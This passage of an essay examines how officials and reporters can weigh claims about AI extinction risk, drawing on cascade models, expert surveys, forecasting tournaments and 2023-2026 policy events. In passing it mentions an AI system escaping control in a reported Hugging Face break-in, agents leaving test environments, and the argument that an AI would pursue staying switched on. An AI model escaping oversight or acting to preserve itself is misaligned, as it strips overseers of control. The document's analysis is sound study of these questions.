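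Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists, argued in *A Failure, but Not of Prediction* (2020) that few people could have known a pandemic was coming, but even a modest chance of one justified preparing. Many reporters had been too reassuring, and most of them seem to have kept their standing. By late March, a reporter who still compared Covid-19 to flu would have stood out.

The year 2000 computer problem shows the opposite pressure. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. The engineer Peter de Jager warned about this in the magazine Computerworld in 1993, under the headline "Doomsday 2000", and for several years most organisations did little. By 1999 preparing was normal. By common estimates the world spent $300 billion or more, and very little broke.

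A US Senate committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000), but the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted, because countries that had done little also had few problems. Even after the deadline, people disagreed about whether the warning had been right. Officials who spent too much had done the same as everyone else. An official who refused to spend anything would have gained little by being right, and would have had no excuse if the pension payments had stopped.

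### What people believe and what they say in public

People who fear for their reputations may hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He uses the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people had privately opposed their governments but pretended to support them, so even opponents didn't know how numerous they were. Once some people protested openly, others found it safer to join them.

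A legislator who privately worries about extinction from AI might keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, which makes the worry look rarer than it is. When alarm is fashionable, a legislator who privately shares Yann LeCun's doubts about that risk has the same reason to keep quiet. Public statements can therefore understate concern about AI at one time and overstate it at another.

ControlAI may have found such a gap in Britain. MPs and staff had told it that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but they misjudged what their colleagues would do in public.

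That doesn't prove the signatories had been worried all along. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed knew little about AI, so many probably formed their opinion during the meeting. To find out how many had kept their concern to themselves, ControlAI would have needed to ask them confidentially before briefing them.

### Granovetter's thresholds and ControlAI's list

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a group's behaviour can change suddenly even if nobody's opinion does. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people stand in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one needs to see a single rioter, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting.

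If the person with a threshold of one had a threshold of two instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a riot in one case and a lone vandal in the other. An observer who counts public supporters can therefore badly misjudge how many people are close to joining.

ControlAI's account of its campaign resembles Granovetter's model. García Martínez reports that the first supporter was the hardest to win, partly because early supporters thought they were taking a bigger risk. The list grew steadily from about 10 supporters to between 40 and 50 as the team gave more briefings. After that, each new supporter took less effort to win, because existing supporters introduced colleagues and MPs could see people they trusted on the list.

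The People's Pledge, the campaign for an EU referendum, had an easier start than ControlAI. Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch, as lgonza and a co-author note. A cautious MP who signed afterwards was joining a well-known politician. ControlAI began without a celebrity supporter or any contacts in Parliament.

Published totals partly support the claim that growth sped up. On 11 November 2025, ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter, less than a week after announcing that it had 85. The total was above 100 on 9 December, according to *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (Clarke, 2025). The campaign therefore gained at least 16 supporters in about five weeks, roughly twice its average pace since it began.

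The list's growth slowed soon after García Martínez wrote, early in 2026, that the message was spreading "faster and faster". Andrea (2026), summarising ControlAI's results up to January, puts the total at more than 110. It was 125 on 5 May, so ControlAI had added at most 14 names in about three months. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still put it at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*.

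Thresholds could explain both the slowdown and the earlier speed. If most remaining politicians would sign only after 300 others had, the list would stall at 125. But by 2026 ControlAI was putting more effort into other countries and into its case for a ban, so it may have had less time to collect signatures.

The faster growth may also have other causes. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, which could have worried many politicians at once. The campaigners also had more practice at explaining the danger. In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians signed a separate letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. Its signatories had already taken a public position on AI safety, so signing ControlAI's statement may have felt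 less risky to them.

### Information cascades

Even an official who doesn't care about reputation may follow colleagues, because they might know something the official doesn't. This can lead to an information cascade, in which people copy earlier public choices and stop using their own information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the process with a simple model.

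In a hypothetical case, officials decide one after another whether to endorse a claim that is initially as likely to be true as false. Each has a private signal that is right two times in three, such as the opinion of a scientist they know. They can see what earlier officials decided but not why. A signal in favour doubles the odds that the claim is true, and a signal against halves them.

1. The first official follows their own signal. Suppose they endorse the claim.
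2. If the second official's signal is also favourable, they endorse it too. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and the chance is 50%. Assume that officials follow their own signal in that case, so the second would reject the claim.
3. If both endorsed it, the third can tell that both had favourable signals. The odds are therefore 4 to 1, or 80%. An unfavourable signal of the third official's own would halve the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, so they endorse the claim anyway.
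4. The fourth knows that the third would have endorsed the claim whatever their signal was, and so learns nothing from the third's decision. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

The first two officials are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine, so when they agree, they are wrong one time in five. If they disagree, their signals cancel out and the next official starts over. A unanimous list of a thousand officials would have the same one in five chance of being wrong, because only the two signals that started the cascade count. If 101 officials had revealed their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

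Bikhchandani and colleagues' own version is slightly worse, because officials toss a coin when their evidence is evenly balanced. By their formula, a cascade is wrong about 29% of the time, hardly better than the 33% for one official deciding alone.

The order of the signals also matters. If two favourable signals come first and two unfavourable ones follow, everyone endorses the claim, but if the order is reversed, everyone rejects it. An eminent person who goes first can make the group less accurate. If the first official's signal is right 68% of the time and everyone else's 67%, the second official will defer to the first, and so will everyone after that. The whole group is then right 68% of the time instead of 80%. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem. A committee chair who wants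 to know what junior members think about AI should likewise ask them first.

In theory, even a long cascade is easy to break. One public report against the claim, as reliable as a single private signal, would bring the odds that the claim is true back to 2 to 1. The next official with an unfavourable signal would then put the claim's probability at 50% and follow that signal.

Experiments suggest that people don't behave quite as the model predicts. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid people to guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the theory predicted them. But Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' guesses much better than rational calculation did. If officials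 often follow that rule, their endorsements carry more information than the model implies.

Cascades also broke less often than the theory suggests. In *Fragility of information cascades*, people whose signals were right four times in five guessed after watching others whose signals were right only two times in three. When their own signal contradicted the cascade, they should have followed it, but they did so only about a third of the time. People seem to give long runs of agreement too much weight.

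The model leaves out two features of real parliaments. Many MPs read the same newspapers or meet the same campaigners, so their signals are seldom independent, and early agreement among them may be worth less than two separate signals. But MPs can also ask each other for reasons, and a legislator who publishes the evidence that persuaded them gives colleagues much more information than one who only signs.

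### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a broader process, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. It depends on the common mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After newspapers had covered the Hugging Face break-in for weeks, people could easily think of an AI system that had escaped control, though the number of such escapes had not changed.

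An availability cascade usually combines learning from others with fear for one's reputation. An official who endorses a claim to avoid disapproval might answer differently in a secret ballot, whereas one in a pure information cascade believes the claim and would give the same answer. Repetition drives an availability cascade, but it adds nothing by itself in the information cascade model, because rational officials know when others are copying.

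Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start these cascades availability entrepreneurs, and note that their motives may be selfish or altruistic. ControlAI fits the term, since it openly aims to make extinction risk common knowledge. An AI company that publicised one medical breakthrough after another, so that people thought of AI's benefits before its dangers, would fit just as well.

Both kinds of cascade can spread true claims as well as false ones. Much of Kuran and Sunstein's article is about scares they consider exaggerated, such as the one over Alar, a chemical used on apples. But their examples also include the struggle for black civil rights, and they think such campaigns often bring neglected problems into the open. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied both ideas to the alarm of September 2026 and rightly concluded that the size of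 Coxon's audience did not make his warning more credible than earlier ones.

Kuran and Sunstein proposed protecting governments from harmful cascades by insulating civil servants better from sudden public demands, and through peer review and a public database of scientific information on risks. These measures would help most where the science is fairly settled. A database on extinction from AI would mostly record disagreement, but it could still keep officials from mistaking a much-repeated claim for a well-tested one.

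### How to tell copying from learning

A growing list of supporters doesn't show whether they copied each other or learned something about AI, but confidential questions would help. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) reports an experiment in which participants revealed their beliefs as well as their choices. This makes it possible to distinguish people who ignored their own information from people who used it and happened to agree with the rest. A researcher could similarly ask lawmakers how likely they think extinction is, and why, before a briefing, after it, and again after they see who else has signed. Lawmakers who change their minds only after seeing the signatures are following colleagues.

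ControlAI could also show the list of colleagues to half of the lawmakers it briefs, chosen at random, and withhold it from the rest until they had decided. If many more in the first group signed, seeing the names would be a large part of why they did. A researcher could let some lawmakers answer anonymously to find out whether they were deferring to their colleagues or were afraid of standing out.

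Comparing separate parliaments is a rougher test. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in separate groups could see which songs others in their group had downloaded. Different songs became popular in each group, so early choices mattered a great deal. ControlAI has also briefed lawmakers in Canada and Germany. If similar shares signed there regardless of who went first, that would suggest that the briefings themselves persuaded people, though it would not show that the briefings were correct.

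New evidence would also affect the two groups differently. Suppose AISI found that a simple safeguard reliably stopped AI agents from leaving their test environments. Supporters who had learned about the danger should become at least somewhat less worried, or be able to explain why the finding didn't matter. Those who had copied their colleagues would probably wait to see what those colleagues did.

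*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach. By May, 93 MPs and peers had signed a milder statement from ControlAI. Comparing the names would show how many of the 93 were willing to go further. The Labour signatories would be especially informative, because they had more to lose by asking for something their own government opposed.

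## Do credentials, consensus and track records show who is right about AI?

An official who doesn't want to copy colleagues can look at experts' credentials, how much they agree, and whose forecasts have come true. Each helps with some questions about AI, but the official can't use any of them to decide whether to believe Hinton and Bengio or LeCun about extinction.

### What AI experts know about AI risk

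LeCun has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, although he shares a Turing Award with two men who think the danger is serious. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who specialises in AI safety, has put the chance at 99%. Eminence in AI may not settle the matter. Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are experts in one branch, such as computer vision, and that this doesn't make them experts in safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert in cybersecurity.

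In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested how well AI experts know the research on AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field ran the survey.

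Of these experts, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, because a risk can warrant researchers' concern even if people generally overstate it.

Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. Bostrom argues, for example, that staying switched on would help an AI achieve most goals. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but in his detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% presumably knew a little.

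Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Of those familiar with the term, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. If all 111 experts answered, about 23 were familiar with the term and about seven of them held this view, roughly two fewer than at the other group's rate.

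Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. The correlation between knowing the terms and worrying about the risks can't show this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is probably believe in astrology more often than people who can't, but that isn't evidence for astrology. The ten or so safety researchers, who knew the terms and worried about the risks, may also account for much of the correlation.

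A small experiment in the same survey gives slightly better evidence. Field assigned each expert at random to read one of four passages: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages changed opinions much. This counts a little against the idea that experts doubt the risks because they know little about them. But few people would change their minds about a whole field after five minutes' reading, and only 87 experts reached this part of the survey.

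Sceptics could point out that Field also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. An official who consulted only specialists in AI safety would largely be deciding the answer by choosing whom to ask, because few people choose that career unless they already think AI is dangerous. On average, these specialists rejected the statement that the risks are overstated (1.6 on a scale from one to five, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry).

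### What 2,778 researchers said about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Its best-known survey, described in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), took place in October 2023. The group tried to contact everyone who had published at any of six leading venues in 2022. It emailed about 20,000 researchers, offered them $50 each and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those it reached, 2,778 (15%) responded.

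Each respondent received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period:

| Cause and period | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, at any time | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
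| AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A median of 5% means that about half the respondents gave 5% or more. The mean is higher because some people gave very large numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, gives the mean, 14.4%, as researchers' estimate of extinction risk within a century. Newspapers in January 2024 mostly reported the median. Both omitted that the figures also cover disempowerment, which would include a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say in what happens. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction.

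The answers are also inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher numbers than people asked about AI advances in general. The medians exaggerate this difference, because the share giving at least 10% was only slightly higher, 51% compared with 47%, which was just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. But the means differ by more than chance would easily explain. People probably gave higher numbers because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

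Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and refused to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that someone will build machines better than people at every task. Respondents did have to assume this for a separate question about the overall effect of such machines, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was also 5%. But the three questions in the table didn't require that assumption, so the objection doesn't explain their results.

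Dietterich's other complaint applies to all of them. He doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and AI Impacts didn't ask them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that it never specified how AI would cause extinction.

Critics have also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond, and have noted that donors linked to effective altruism helped fund AI Impacts. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* (2025) that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners can't have produced the figure. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it supports Dietterich's point. If people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be little more than the number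 people naturally write down for something unlikely but possible.

The wording of a question can change the answers enormously. In another study, by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk from AI almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that researchers who meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1% rather than 5%. That seems right, but it is unclear whether they would still have answered 5% after seeing the odds for lightning.

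The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people at an event on the subject at Harvard, and their mean estimate before it began was 50.5%.

### The researchers' main worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a newer and larger survey from June and July 2024, with 4,260 responses from people who had written papers on AI. Only 3% named existential risk as the one thing that worried them most. More people named malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk. The survey also found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

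They see the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets. It does show that few researchers think of AI mainly as a threat to human survival. But a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. Likewise, 86% of the AI Impacts respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven possible problems.

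Response rates are another reason for caution. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited. The AI Impacts survey had a higher response rate, but in both surveys the people who didn't respond may think differently from those who did.

In an April 2026 article on paid creators, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, the Washington Post stated that most AI experts in academia and industry see "no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species". This seems to contradict the 5% figure from AI Impacts.

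The Post's sentence could be true even if researchers put the risk of extinction at 5%. Spread evenly over a century, that risk is about 1 in 2,000 each year, which few people would call imminent. A researcher may also think 5% is a sensible guess while believing that no experiment or theory supports it. But the Post named no survey, and neither the 2023 survey nor the 2024 one asked researchers whether claims of imminent danger have scientific support. A reporter could have written that about half of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similar, and that few in the 2024 survey named it as their main worry. Both surveys predate the Hugging Face break-in, which may have changed some minds.

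Researchers agree more about what to do. In 2023, 70% of AI Impacts' respondents thought society should give AI safety research higher priority, and only 17% of Field's experts thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. An official could fairly cite expert opinion to support funding such research, but not to support slowing AI down, at least on these figures: 35% of the 2023 respondents were most optimistic about slower progress over the next five years, 38% about faster progress and 27% about the current speed.

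### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a four-month tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other threats. Others were superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well at predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

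Nobody can score those estimates yet, but 38 of the 172 questions have been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
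| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A single surprise proves little, since something with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. Four surprises in the same direction suggest that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. But the four are not independent tests, because the same improvements in language models led to all four.

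Although the domain experts were more accurate on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions. Both expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so an official would usually do better to consult a group than to look for one brilliant forecaster.

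### Early forecasts by people who warn and people who doubt

Some of the best-known AI risk sources have made predictions that anyone can now check:

| Source and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's institute, about 2001 | An AI it planned to build would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals were still recruiting radiologists in 2025 |
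| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Wide American controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million | Right on both |
| Yudkowsky, November 2021 | At least a 16% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | It happened |
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly |
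| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, would still make things up | Right |

Hinton and Yudkowsky's institute both expected too much of AI. Hinton made his forecast in 2016, before he began to warn of catastrophe, and the institute made its forecast when it was hoping to build its AI. LeCun expected too little, and because he had said "never", a single counterexample was enough to prove him wrong.

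Yudkowsky's two forecasts show why a few correct predictions are poor evidence of skill. He gave AI a better chance at the Olympiad than the superforecasters did, and twice the 8% given in the same discussion by Paul Christiano, another researcher who worries about AI catastrophe. But a person who always expects rapid progress will look wise in any decade when progress is rapid. To separate skill from temperament, a reporter would need many dated forecasts with probabilities, including some where the person expected AI to fail.

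The table also contains only famous statements, which people remember because they were strikingly right or wrong. So it can't show whether people who warn have a better record than people who doubt. The tournament is a fairer comparison, since all its participants faced the same questions and couldn't choose afterwards which answers to publicise.

### Why good forecasts about AI's abilities don't settle the risk

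To estimate the chance of catastrophe, a forecaster needs at least two numbers: the chance that someone builds an AI able to overpower humanity, and the chance that it leads to catastrophe if someone does. Suppose Ann puts the first at 90% and the second at 1%, while Bill puts both at 30%. Ann's overall estimate is 0.9% and Bill's is 9%. If such an AI is built, Ann will have made the better forecast of AI's capabilities. But we can't tell from its arrival alone which of them was right about the second number, and Ann's estimate of catastrophe will have risen only to 1%, while Bill's will have risen to 30%.

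In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. If the most accurate forecasters had been consistently more worried or less worried than the others, an official would have had a modest reason to lean towards their view.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress give them a reason to reconsider their 0.38% estimate, but perhaps not a strong one. If they assumed a 50% chance that someone would build a dangerous enough AI by 2100, becoming certain of it would only double their estimate to 0.76%, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%.

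Faster progress could also make each new system more dangerous, because people would have less time to prepare for it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a newer panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which is far short of extinction. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. On that view, a forecaster who assumed slow progress should raise the estimate about fivefold if progress turns out to be rapid. However, nobody has tested the judgement that faster progress is more dangerous.

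### Should governments use extinction probabilities?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these numbers at all. A government that restricts what people may do has to be able to explain why, they write, and it can't do so by citing a forecaster's hunch. They consider three ways to justify a probability:

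- Past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nobody has comparable cases for extinction from AI.
- A reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate how often larger ones should occur. No such theory predicts what people will build or whether they will lose control of it.
- The forecaster's own judgement. This may deserve trust if the forecaster has a good record, but someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting whether aliens will land, and extinction from AI may be just as different from anything forecasters have practised on.

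Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who differs only in never going below 1%, even for far less likely events. If the two forecast different events, it could take around a hundred million forecasts to show which is better. One common scoring rule gives an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens, so it is safer to guess high. They also suspect that the people who give estimates are not typical. Many AI researchers chose the field because they believe AI can change the world, and people who already worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

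The scoring problem is less severe than their example suggests. Suppose a tournament asks everyone about the same 300 unrelated rare events. If a forecaster gives each a 1% chance and none happens, the forecaster is probably guessing too high, because if the forecasts were accurate, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the events happened. A tournament could therefore identify people who exaggerate rare dangers in general, but it could not show that someone who estimates the risk of dam failures well can do the same for AI, so their point about unfamiliar events still holds.

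Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied the following month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She points out that everyone who discusses policy makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that restricting AI development would increase the risk, which raises the question of how much.

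In one of Hickman's examples, a person puts extinction risk at one in a million but would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have spotted it if the person had said "extremely unlikely" and "very unlikely".

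Hickman also values forecasts because they change as evidence arrives. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars but a weaker one for forecasting extinction from AI, because forecasters have many past wars to learn from and Metaculus users could see within weeks that they had been right to worry.

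AI Impacts defends its survey more modestly. People often used to claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and it says the survey disproves this, however unreliable the individual numbers are. It recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and as a reason to study the danger more closely.

Officials can often avoid relying on a particular estimate of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. For example, requiring labs to report serious incidents places little burden on them and would probably be worthwhile whether the chance of extinction is 0.01% or 10%. A worldwide halt to AI development might be justified at 10% but would be very hard to justify at 0.01%, so a legislator who votes on a halt has to rely on some estimate of the risk, even an unstated one.

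## How has the standing of AI risk sources changed since 2023?

In 2023, governments started listening to people who warn of AI catastrophe. They listened much less in 2024 and early 2025, then more in 2026 than they had in 2023. Officials who listened to a warning didn't necessarily believe it, or change policy if they did. Sceptics kept their access to officials throughout, but by late 2026 they had to answer warnings they could once ignore.

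### Hinton's departure and the Bletchley summit

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to Lichtenberg, he told The New York Times that he used to think general AI was decades away and was now lowering that estimate. Unlike Hawking, whom Ng could fairly call an outsider, Hinton worked in the field. He also admitted that he had misjudged it, which eminent people seldom do without a reason.

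Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement at the end of that month let reporters present the risk of extinction as a dispute between founders of modern AI. In Hallin's terms, the subject was entering the sphere of legitimate controversy. Many commentators still thought the idea absurd. The columnist in The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) asked whether it was "really credible" that people would let their own computers enslave them, and wrote that humanity "can be stupid but it is not mad". Two weeks later, The Irish Times' *Forget Skynet, AI is more likely to terminate low-pay jobs* (2023) pointed out that many of the people predicting a Terminator-style disaster were heavily invested in the technology.

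The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration didn't mention extinction, so a government could sign it without accepting Hinton's view.

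The summit also led to modest policy changes. Britain turned a temporary taskforce into the testing institute now called AISI, and governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Critics of AI's present harms felt they had lost out, and more than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals complained to Sunak that the summit left out the workers and communities AI already affected.

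### California's veto and the Paris summit

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while LeCun, Ng, Fei-Fei Li, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

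Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size rather than by how people would use them. The bill's supporters had persuaded both houses of the legislature and, to judge by his message, partly persuaded Newsom. He then asked Li and other academics to help develop a better approach. A year later he signed a milder law that drew on the academics' advice and exempts smaller companies from its strictest requirements.

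Governments' interest in safety fell further at the next big summit, in Paris in February 2025. The US vice-president, J.D. Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also said he suspected that large companies asking for safety rules wanted to protect themselves. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

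Bengio's team had published the first *International AI Safety Report* less than two weeks before the Paris summit, to inform the people attending. Since Bletchley, the US administration had changed and other governments had grown more afraid of falling behind in AI, but the evidence for danger had not weakened.

### Two meetings in the House of Representatives

On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collects some of the members' remarks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, echoed a witness's view that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Raja Krishnamoorthi,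 another Democrat, was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

The witness was Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network. His background probably helped, because a member who would have distrusted a rationalist from Berkeley could treat loss of control as another national security problem, alongside China's weapons. However, Transformer chose the most striking remarks from a long hearing. Its writer admitted that his optimism might be wishful thinking, and recalled that Washington had also seemed to wake up to AI risk in spring 2023.

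That same week, on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Many senators wanted to protect children, musicians or states' powers, so the vote is poor evidence that they had come to fear extinction from AI.

Another House meeting, on 16 April 2026, shows how ordinary the subject had become. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable where members of a House subcommittee questioned executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank that Hodan Omaar had represented at Schumer's forum, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but added that the federal government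 should seriously fund research on AI safety.

When Peter Doocy put much the same question to the White House three years earlier, he got a laugh. Atkinson, a sceptic, gave Crane a considered answer. People who warn about AI risk gained standing from that, even though the answer went against them, and Atkinson lost nothing by taking the question seriously.

The members asked mostly about more immediate problems, including fake pornography, federal workers who give chatbots sensitive data, and the energy that AI uses. Many were also uneasy about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because of its ability to hack. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put common-sense guardrails in place.

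### The letter from 1,100 employees

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg notes that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

The letter had two advantages over earlier warnings from insiders. The signatories still worked on the newest models, whereas Hinton and Leike spoke after they had left. And a reporter could hardly suspect 1,100 people of acting on a grudge, as they might with one resigning employee. But signing probably carried little risk for junior researchers, since they were agreeing in public with a founder of the company. The signatories also shared colleagues and sources of information, so they don't count as 1,100 independent judgements.

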